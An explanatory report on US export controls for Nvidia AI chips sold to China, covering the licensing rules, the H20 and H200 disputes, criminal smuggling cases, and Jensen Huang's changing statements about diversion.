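# Nvidia on AI chip smuggling, export compliance and US enforcement

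## What Nvidia says, and the rules it must follow

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's fastest chips to China because it fears they will strengthen China's armed forces. Nvidia chips have still reached China, some lawfully under government licences and others through smugglers. By late 2026 journalists and members of Congress were asking how much the company had known about the smuggling.

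Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, presented the company's position to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully". He said he believed the company "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them to China or expected to divert them. Nvidia had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, but Huang now accepted that it was happening and added that no company could stop it alone.

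Huang's assurance is narrower than it may sound. It covers only restricted chips, so it excludes any that Nvidia could legally sell to China. It also covers only Nvidia's customers, and the company that buys the chips is often not the one that ends up using them. Huang vouched only for what Nvidia believes about its buyers, which doesn't establish where the chips went. Nvidia's position therefore depends on which chips are legal to sell, what counts as diversion, and how much a seller has to find out about its buyers.

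### The export rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls, which forbid sending listed goods to certain countries or buyers without government permission. That permission is an export licence, which lets a stated quantity of an item go to a stated buyer. The rules are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They govern exports from the United States, "re-exports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers to a new user or use within a foreign country. An ordinary sale between two companies inside the United States is none of these.

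The official reason for restricting AI chips is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security said its early rules limited China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage", and it has since named weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation among its concerns. Commercial rivalry is also a reason. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the controls as part of a wider effort to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power for leading AI models, including civilian ones.

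The rules have tightened and loosened several times. In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. In October 2023 it lowered the performance limits, which then covered chips that Nvidia had slowed down to stay under the old ones. It also extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' operations in other countries. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed for China. In 2026 BIS licensed sales of the stronger H200 to Chinese buyers case by case, after President Trump announced a policy on these sales. The policy left out the newer Blackwell chips, according to CBS News' *Trump says he's letting Nvidia sell some AI chips to China*.

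The latest step concerns third countries. BIS filed the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Two of its parts bear directly on Nvidia's sales:

- **Five more countries.** Advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. Chips bound for companies with a head office, or an ultimate parent, in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.
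- **Data centres that serve Chinese companies.** An exporter needs a licence for any country if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with a head office or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, is exempt.

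Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, the rules' measure of chip power. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold, a modest cluster for a company training leading models. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work between sites, because BIS adds together data centres that work as one over a network.

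The licence requirement can also arise after the sale. If a data centre in Thailand buys its chips for local customers and later takes on a Chinese customer above the threshold, whoever makes the change needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original purchase. Operators that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports to them. BIS also expects chip exporters and data centres to look into who owns and controls their customers, directly or indirectly.

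The same rule formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for licensing advanced chips worldwide. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the plan, but took a year and a half to replace it. During that time, a company in Malaysia or Singapore with no Chinese parent could generally import Nvidia's best chips without a licence.

### From Nvidia to the tenant

A chip usually passes through several companies before anyone uses it. Nvidia designs it and pays a contract manufacturer to make it. A server maker such as Supermicro or Gigabyte then builds it into a computer, often with eight chips in each. The server maker sells the machine to the company that will run it or to a distributor that resells it. Fortune (2024), citing a Reuters report, named the Chinese company Inspur as one of Nvidia's major distributors in China. Many machines end up with cloud partners,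 the data centre companies in Nvidia's partner programme that rent out computing on its chips. Their customers may be AI developers or may resell the computing time.

Nvidia can examine the company that it sells to. Huang told the senators that a global team evaluates potential sales, carries out due diligence and looks for red flags, meaning signs that goods may be headed for a forbidden user, use or place. Its view gets worse from there:

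- When a server maker ships a machine, Nvidia depends on the server maker for the name and address of the buyer.
- When a distributor or a first owner resells the machine, Nvidia may not learn of the sale at all.
- Once the machine is running, the cloud partner knows who its tenants are. Nvidia knows only if the partner passes the names on, and the partner may not know who stands behind a tenant that sublets.

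Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to monitor installed chips. Huang presented it as a way to detect and prevent smuggling. It is an attempt to recover some of the information Nvidia loses about its chips once they are sold.

The long chain also divides the legal duties among several companies. The exporter is the company that sends the machine abroad, often a server maker or reseller. Nvidia could therefore comply with the law in all its own sales while someone two or three sales later breaks it. How far this protects Nvidia depends on what it knew, because the EAR also apply to a seller who goes ahead with a sale knowing that a violation will follow.

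### What diversion is

Diversion means moving a controlled item, without the required licence, to a country or user other than the one declared. For example, a server declared for a data centre in Malaysia is diverted if it goes on to Shenzhen without a licence, or if it stays in Malaysia but goes to a user whom the exporter concealed.

Where a chip turns up does not by itself show that it was diverted. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported on purchases by institutions to which the United States restricts exports. Such reports are good grounds for suspicion, but showing that a particular purchase involved diversion requires knowing which chip it was, whether anyone held a licence, and what the exporter had declared.

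A licensed sale to China is the easiest case to distinguish from smuggling, because the US government has approved it. *For Compliance Teams* (Kenyon, 2026), a newsletter piece for people who vet customers, cites approvals for nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. A Chinese data centre may therefore have obtained all its Nvidia hardware legally.

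A purchase outside China by a Chinese-owned company is harder to classify, because the rules depend on whether the chips are exported from the United States. BIS notes in the November rule that exports of advanced chips already needed a licence if they were for a company whose ultimate parent has its head office in China, wherever the company itself was. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore was therefore treated much like its parent. An exporter that shipped to that subsidiary openly but without a licence would break the rules, but this would not be diversion in the strict sense, since the chips went where the exporter had declared. It would be diversion if the buyer had disguised its ownership. When a Chinese-owned company takes delivery inside the United States, there is no export, so the licence requirement does not apply.

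Remote access means renting computing time on chips that stay in another country. A company in Beijing can train a model on machines in Malaysia while the machines remain with their declared owner at the declared address. No rule dealt with this specifically before November 2026, and the industry generally treated it as legal. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, seems to have seen it the same way. In the committee's statement, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he welcomed the new rule as closing "loopholes China has been exploiting for years", and a loophole is by definition legal to use.

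BIS may take a stricter view of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule contains "significant but contestable" assertions about their legal status, and the firm advises operators to reassess their enforcement risk. The firm's doubts look reasonable. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that the existing ones did not go as far. The rule also allows a 90-day period for licensing services already under way, which would be odd if those services had always been illegal. Particular deployments could still have broken other rules, for instance if the chips had gone to a Chinese-owned operator without a licence.

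### The Chinese-owned companies in California

A case reported six days after the rule took effect involves nearly all of these distinctions. *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (CBS News, 25 November 2026) reported that at least two of Nvidia's Californian customers had Chinese owners. Kenyon quotes the main findings. One of the companies is a "preferred partner" of Nvidia, owned by a Chinese firm whose chief executive graduated from a Chinese military university. The other changed its name after the US government blacklisted its parent. Some of these Chinese-owned companies then leased or sold chips to companies in Southeast Asia. *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) names the two companies as RiCloud AI and Aivres, and notes that the US government accuses neither of wrongdoing.

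"Leased or sold" could describe several transactions, which the law treats differently. The table shows how the rules apply to each one, using Malaysia as the example and assuming nobody involved knows of a plan to break the rules later.

| Act | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia or a server maker delivers chips to the Chinese-owned company in California | Lawful without a licence: no export | No change |
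| That company keeps the chips in California and rents computing time to a Malaysian customer | Lawful without a licence | No change: the new control concerns data centres abroad |
| It ships the chips to its own site in Malaysia and leases them out there | Licence needed, because of the Chinese parent | Licence needed |
| It sells and ships the chips to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent | Lawful without a licence | Licence needed |
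| The Malaysian company rents computing time to an AI developer in China | Generally treated as lawful | Licence needed above the threshold |
| Anyone sends the chips on to China | Licence needed; diversion without one | Licence needed; diversion without one |

On this reading, Nvidia's sales to the two companies were lawful, and so was a straightforward resale to an independent Malaysian buyer. But a lease in which the Chinese-owned company kept title to the chips and placed them abroad already needed a licence well before November. Whether this happened depends on where the machines were and who held title to them.

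The parent company is on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the foreign companies it names, but that listing has limited effect here. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, then suspended it that November. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, a parent's listing does not automatically apply to its subsidiaries. Even if the affiliates rule were in force, the restrictions would cover exports, and a delivery in California is not an export.

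The CBS News report shows how little Nvidia's assurance covers, though taken alone it does not show diversion or contradict what Huang told the Senate. Kenyon complains that compliance staff too often stop once they have confirmed that a buyer is American and not on any list, and both of these companies could pass that test. Under the November rule, such a company needs a licence to send the chips to an independent buyer in Malaysia or Singapore. But the rule did not restrict the sale in California, so a Chinese-owned company there can still buy chips that its parent could not import without a licence.

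## Chips designed for China and the dispute over licences

Huang's assurance to the Senate concerned only restricted chips. Nvidia can legally sell a chip to China if the chip scores below the limits in the rules or if the government licenses it despite the restrictions. Nvidia relied on designing chips to score below the limits until April 2025 and has depended on licences since.

### Designing under the limits

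The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure of computing power close to today's total processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, its leading chip of 2020, met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes a second. To make the A800 for China, Nvidia kept the A100's computing power but slowed its links to 400 gigabytes a second. It then cut the H100's links from 900 gigabytes a second to 400 and sold the result as the H800.

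Slow links between chips are a handicap when thousands of them train one model, because the chips must constantly exchange results. But good engineers can work around much of the problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained V3, then among the best models in the world, on 2,048 H800s.

BIS closed this route in October 2023. As the National Law Review explains, the new rule dropped the test of link speed. It relied instead on total processing performance and performance density, which is that score divided by the chip's relevant area in square millimetres. The density test catches small chips that a buyer could combine into something as powerful as a large one. Export Compliance Daily gives the thresholds, which form two tiers:

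- **Upper tier:** total processing performance of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- **Lower tier:** total processing performance from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, falls just outside both tiers. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total is 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 1.3% below the limit of 2,400. By most accounts Nvidia makes it from the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100, with part of the circuitry switched off. Its density is therefore 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, which is below the limit of 3.2.

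The same sum for the H100 gives 989 × 16, or about 15,800, and a density of 19.4. Both figures are more than three times the upper-tier limits. (Nvidia advertises about twice as many operations for the H100, but that figure assumes a shortcut that skips zeros, and the rule does not count it.)

| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Links between chips (gigabytes a second) |
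|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 900 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 4.8 | 900 |

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's computing power, which makes it a poor chip for training large models. But to produce each new piece of text, a chip running a finished model has to read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations. If a model has 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, an H20 can read all 70 gigabytes about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times, so the H20 could be faster for a single user. The H100 is faster when a service handles many users at once or reads long prompts, since both need more calculation. The H20 also has the H100's full link speed, because link speed was no longer a criterion in the 2023 rule.

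Designing to the limit in this way was lawful. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) had itself noted that "compliance programs are designed to follow the rules as they are written". In December 2023, however, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned a defence conference that if companies redesigned a chip around a particular limit in a way that let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". But Nvidia sold the H20 in China for more than a year before the government acted, and by then Raimondo had left office.

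### The H20 dispute of 2025

Nvidia disclosed the new restriction in a filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator. The government had told the company on 9 April 2025 that the H20 now needed a licence, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. It also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, the two features Nvidia had preserved. The government said it was acting because of the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. It did not change the published thresholds, so a chip could now comply with all of them and still need a licence.

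Nvidia expected the decision to cost it up to $5.5 billion in unsaleable stock and purchase commitments. The charge came to $4.5 billion because Nvidia could reuse some of the materials. It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the restriction, and could not ship another $2.5 billion.

In July Nvidia announced that the US government had assured it that it would grant licences. Two weeks later China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged "backdoor safety risks" in the H20. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts who believed Nvidia could locate its chips and disable them remotely. The regulator also pointed to a proposal in Congress to require tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor.

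In August President Trump confirmed an arrangement under which Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. Lawyers objected because the Export Control Reform Act, under which BIS operates, prohibits fees for export licence applications, and the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exported goods because the charge rose with the value of the cargo and so was a tax rather than a fee for a service. A 15% share of revenue looks open to the same objection.

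The government could reply that the companies had agreed to pay. Nvidia was the obvious party to challenge the arrangement, but it wanted the licences. Still, it warned investors that a demand for part of its revenue could expose it to litigation and help competitors that did not have to pay.

The arrangement had little practical effect. Fortune (2025) reported that a few Chinese customers had received licences since July, but that Nvidia made no H20 sales to China in the quarter it reported in August. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said the US government had not published a regulation requiring the payment. According to VectorShift's summary of the next quarter's earnings call, H20 sales were about $50 million of Nvidia's $57 billion revenue, and the large orders it had hoped for never arrived. The summary attributed this to geopolitics and stronger competition in China. The Chinese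 government no longer wanted its companies to depend on the H20 by the time the US was willing to allow its export.

### The H200 licences

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's computing power, if the US government received 25% of the sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect in January. The bureau had previously presumed that it would deny export licences for such chips. It now agreed to review applications case by case for chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second.

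These ceilings are just above the MI325X's scores of about 20,900 and 6.0, so BIS evidently set them to fit chips that already existed, such as this one from AMD. A chip also had to be on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia could not design a new chip to match the ceilings and qualify for the easier review.

Under the conditions, shipments of a product to China could not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States, and they could not delay American orders. The buyer had to screen remote users, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment. The easier review applied only to deliveries in China and Macau. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of obtaining H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou than for one in Malaysia, where BIS still presumed it would refuse a licence.

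The testing requirement also let the government collect its money through an import tariff. Nvidia's manufacturer makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that applications to send chips to China from abroad still faced a presumption of refusal. The chips had to pass through the United States, where the government could charge a 25% tariff. This avoids the most direct form of the constitutional objection to the 15% arrangement, though a critic could call the tariff a disguised export tax.

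### What the licensing records show

Export licence applications are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released data on Nvidia's and AMD's applications to export AI chips to China. The two companies had asked to sell a combined 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) gives separate figures for each chipmaker in some of the largest entries:

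| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | none listed |
| DiDi | none listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | none listed | 75,000 |

The records describe these transactions as "Approved, not shipped" as of 11 May 2026, so reports that the United States "sold" China nearly 900,000 chips are wrong. The same error appears in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), where the former US official Chris McGuire calls it "astonishing" that companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies received over 30% of the chips sent. The listed buyers, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, were approved to receive 272,000 chips, or 31% of the approved total. Some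 of them joined the list only after BIS had approved their licences.

McGuire's broader doubt about how seriously BIS reviewed the applications has better support. Every application listed the risk of diversion as "low". Nvidia's applications also named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast called fake and suspected of being fronts for smuggling. The New York Times had found empty offices and links to sanctioned companies. It is unclear whether BIS approved sales involving Maginfra or New Matrix. If it did, it may have licensed chips without knowing who would really use them. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon, however, concluded from the same data that BIS was not approving everything "willy nilly", since it had approved one chip in four.

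Nvidia's accounts give a better idea of deliveries. In its August 2026 forecast, Nvidia assumed no data centre computing revenue from China in the next quarter. It then made $2.4 billion in revenue there from licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. Kress, who ran the company during Huang's brief absence in November, disclosed the figure and said, without giving a reason, that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

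$2.4 billion would buy roughly 80,000 to 96,000 H200s if each costs $25,000 to $30,000. That fits another Reuters report that several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to allow large-scale imports, a figure that is harder to reconcile with the others. The AMD approvals in the table come to 300,000, so the records to May allow for at most about 580,000 Nvidia chips. And if Nvidia had booked 600,000 chips as sold that quarter, $2.4 billion would work out at $4,000 each, far below any plausible price. BIS may have approved more chips after May and most of the Hong Kong stock may have been unsold, or the estimate may be too high. Chinese companies most likely received tens of thousands of licensed H200s, a small fraction of the number approved.

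### Nvidia's case for selling

At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying to justify selling to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The policy argument for the sales deserves an answer whether or not her accusation is true. It rests on several premises, some stronger than others.

**American technology should be the world standard.** Most AI developers write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its own chips. When Chinese developers use it too, their tools and published models make Nvidia's chips more useful everywhere, and switching to a Chinese chip becomes harder. The Trump administration accepted this argument. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that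 he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

Beijing can admit enough Nvidia chips to keep its AI companies competitive while pushing them towards domestic chips in the long term. The missing H20 orders and the import restrictions on the H200 suggest that it is doing something like this. If so, the United States would be supplying China with computing power without securing its lasting dependence on American chips.

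**Export controls help Chinese rivals.** Every customer Nvidia loses gives Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, more money and experience. In May 2025, Huang called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. BIS acknowledged in 2023 that the restrictions might give Chinese suppliers an opening.

But this assumes that Huawei lacks customers. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, well short of what Chinese companies wanted. As long as production is the bottleneck, Huawei can sell whatever it makes, and each Nvidia chip adds to China's total computing power. The premise was weak when Nvidia used it to argue for the H20, though it will grow stronger as Chinese factories catch up.

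**China's military is unlikely to depend on American chips.** Huang argued in July 2025 that it could not rely on a supply that Washington might cut off at any time. The backdoor allegations give this some support, since a government that suspects a chip can be switched off remotely would be unlikely to put it in a missile. One commenter on the October 2022 rule also cited research finding that Chinese military systems mostly used older, domestic chips.

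BIS replied that advanced chips were critical for the most advanced weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, and for the supercomputers that help design them. This is the stronger argument, because a laboratory doesn't need a reliable supply of H200s to benefit from them. If it designs a weapon or trains a model on them this year, it keeps the result even if the supply stops next year. BIS added that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian companies and the armed forces share technology, makes it hard to tell which purchases are purely civilian. Still, a company's place on the Pentagon's list does not show that its H200s will be used for military work.

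Huang's point about the military also undermines the first premise. If the military will not rely on chips that Washington can withhold, Alibaba has good reason not to either, especially after the abrupt decision on the H20. Nvidia would have to explain why the threat of a cut-off deters the military, but not commercial buyers, from depending on its chips.

A commenter on the October 2022 rule told BIS that sales to China pay for American research. The argument is sound in principle, but it has become less pressing for Nvidia. The company reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, twice the figure of a year earlier, and licensed chips for China brought in 2% of that.

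### Who gets the chips first

The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill by the Republican senator Jim Banks, responded to another concern about these sales, that they might leave American buyers short of chips. It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but the final law, agreed that December, did not include it.

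Nvidia lobbied against the bill. It said it never deprived American customers to serve others, and that the bill would restrict competition worldwide to solve a problem that did not exist. Huang told reporters in Washington that the bill would do the United States more harm than the AI Diffusion Rule.

Nvidia's own account weakens the claim that there was no supply problem. According to VectorShift's summary of the November 2025 earnings call, the company said that cloud providers had sold out of computing capacity and that manufacturing was one of the constraints on supply. Nvidia could answer that American customers mostly wanted newer chips than the ones it hoped to sell to China, but that helps only if making the older chips does not use factory capacity that could have made newer ones.

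The January 2026 rule required exporters selling H200s to China to certify that the sales would not delay American orders or divert manufacturing capacity from chips for American users. Nvidia applied for licences on those terms, a month after Congress dropped a bill with a similar aim.

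## The claim that there was no evidence of diversion

Nvidia rated the risk of diversion as "low" in its licence applications. In public, the company had gone further, denying any sign of diversion.

Critics most often quote Huang's denial to Bloomberg in Taipei on 17 May 2025: "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (Droulers, 2025) records his two reasons. He said that Nvidia's flagship Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so nobody could carry one off in a backpack, and that customers knew the rules and wanted to keep buying, so "they monitor themselves very carefully".

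Nvidia made two more arguments over the following months. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported large-scale smuggling, and Nvidia replied that building data centres from smuggled chips was "a losing proposition" because the company serviced and supported only authorised products. In December The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips. According to its sources, smugglers had set up data centres outside China to pass inspection, then dismantled them and shipped the parts. Nvidia called the idea of such "phantom data centers" "farfetched" and said it had seen no substantiation and received no tips, but would pursue any it received.

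The December statement was narrower than Huang's claim in May that no evidence of diversion existed. It covered only what Nvidia had seen of one kind of scheme.

### The reversal

Huang gave up the denial on 1 December 2026, in a closed session of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, according to Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat. Meeks said Huang "now agrees that some NVIDIA chips had been diverted to China" (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026).

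This is a political opponent's paraphrase, and the committee had not released a transcript by the time Huang appeared before the Senate. Wang (2026) reported in *Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress* that a committee summary described apparent contradictions between Huang's testimony and that of Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel. CBS News reported in *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) that Huang mostly answered "I do not recall" or "I don't know" over nearly 12 hours.

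At the Senate hearing two days later, Huang was asked whether smuggling was taking place and said that, "regretfully", he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026) gives his fuller answer, in which he said there are "sources of leakages" between Nvidia and the data centres that end up with its chips.

He did not say how many chips had leaked, which models they were or who had moved them. By saying the leaks happened further down the supply chain, he could admit the smuggling while maintaining that Nvidia had complied with the law.

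### The criminal cases

The best evidence comes from US prosecutors. Nvidia is not a defendant in any of the cases below.

| Announced | Goods | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, Florida | 400 A100s exported; ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | $3.89 million received from China | Four people charged |
| December 2025, Texas | H100s and H200s | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two others charged |
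| March 2026, New York | Supermicro servers with restricted Nvidia chips | At least $510 million diverted, out of $2.5 billion bought | One guilty plea; one defendant denies the charges; one was a fugitive in March |
| October 2026, California | Servers with US-made AI processors | More than $300 million | One man charged |

The Texas case is the strongest evidence because it includes convictions for the exports themselves. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. They had falsified shipping papers and received more than $50 million from China. The offences ran from October 2024 to May 2025, the month of Huang's denial. The $160 million total includes attempted exports and some shipments to places other than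 China, so it does not measure how much arrived there. The department announced the case on 8 December 2025, the day Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200.

The Supermicro case is much larger. Prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert the server maker's machines: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; a manager in its Taiwan office; and an outside broker. A company in Southeast Asia allegedly ordered servers as if for its own use and sent them on to China. The defendants allegedly hid this from Supermicro's compliance staff with false documents and non-working replicas of the servers.

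Both totals that circulate for this case come from the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The $2.5 billion is the value of all the servers that the Southeast Asian company bought from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. The $510 million is the minimum value of the American-assembled servers that allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors describe "massive quantities" reaching China over the whole period but give no total. If they are right, the total is at least $510 million and could approach $2.5 billion.

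Those few weeks ended around the time Huang told Bloomberg there was no evidence of any diversion. He may not have known about the shipments, but if they took place, his statement was badly wrong.

The broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not prove that Liaw took part. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men.

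The Florida case is small by comparison. Prosecutors alleged that four people used a company with "Realtor" in its name, which never handled any property, to buy chips and export them through Malaysia and Thailand, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). The newest case concerns Greg Lui, whose company allegedly sent servers to China without licences in 2023 and 2024, according to CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026).

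### Nvidia's reasons against the evidence

Huang's point about weight is true of the Grace Blackwell system he named. It is a full rack with up to 72 graphics processors, too big to hide in luggage. But Nvidia also sells chips in much smaller units. A typical server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, and a single H100 card weighs little more than a kilogram. The cases above concern A100s, H100s, H200s and B200s, in servers or as separate chips, rather than Grace Blackwell racks.

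The servers' weight also does little to stop smugglers who use ordinary freight. If an eight-chip server costs $300,000 to $500,000, then $510 million buys between 1,000 and 1,700 of them, weighing roughly 130 to 220 tonnes in total. Prosecutors allege that a shipment of about that size reached China within weeks. The smugglers in these cases relied on false paperwork, which works as well for large shipments as for small ones.

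After the Florida arrests, Nvidia described the goods as older products on the secondary market and said that even small sales of this kind received strict scrutiny. That description was fair for the A100, which came out in 2020, but it does not fit the Supermicro case, where the indictment also names the B200 among the restricted chips. The B200 belonged to Nvidia's newest generation in the spring of 2025, and the servers came from a major manufacturer.

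The claim that customers police themselves is partly true, because a large server maker has much to lose if it can no longer buy from Nvidia. Supermicro had a compliance team, which audited the Southeast Asian buyer in August 2025. According to prosecutors, the team saw replicas. Nvidia could fairly say that criminals deceived a customer that was trying to follow the rules.

But this defence undermines Huang's argument that Nvidia could rely on its customers' checks. A company may want to protect its supply of chips while someone inside it wants the revenue from a forbidden sale. A front company has even less reason to protect its supply, because it can close once the goods have gone. Nvidia's dismissal of phantom data centres as farfetched also looks complacent, because only months earlier someone had allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of fake servers to deceive inspectors.

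Smuggled chips are a worse purchase than authorised ones. The Financial Times found Chinese buyers paying about 50% more than the American price for B200 servers, without a warranty. If a buyer also lost a tenth of its working chips each year and could not replace them, it would have about 90% of its original capacity on average over three years. It would then pay about two-thirds more for each year of working chip than an American buyer with full support. A company with no lawful way to get an equally fast chip may well accept that.

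Restricted Nvidia chips evidently reached many buyers in China. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were repairing them, and that one firm handled up to 500 a month. The chips included H100s, which Nvidia had always needed a licence to sell to China. Nvidia replied that only it and its approved partners could give customers the support they needed. Nvidia may be right about the quality of the repairs, but people can still buy chips that are a poor investment, so its argument doesn't show that smuggling was rare.

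That leaves the claim that there was no evidence. By May 2025 there was a good deal of it in public:

- In August 2024 the New York Times described a trade in restricted chips in Shenzhen. One seller told the paper of a $103 million delivery of servers containing more than 2,000 Nvidia chips.
- In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The government said the machines had gone to Malaysia and that it was trying to find out whether they had gone further.
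- In April 2025 the House committee on China wrote to Nvidia asking for details of its sales across Asia.

NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang told the Senate he had learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, was diverting chips to China. Knowing of the investigation also gave him a reason for caution. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

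Nvidia can reply that press reports and investigations are not proof. No court had convicted anyone in the cases above when Huang spoke in May, and the government may have kept its own findings from the company. Meeks himself wants to know why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its national security concerns. Gioino (2026) reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator has demanded letters from the Commerce Department that would show what Nvidia was told. A specific warning sent before May 2025 would seriously weaken Nvidia's account, while the absence of one would help it.

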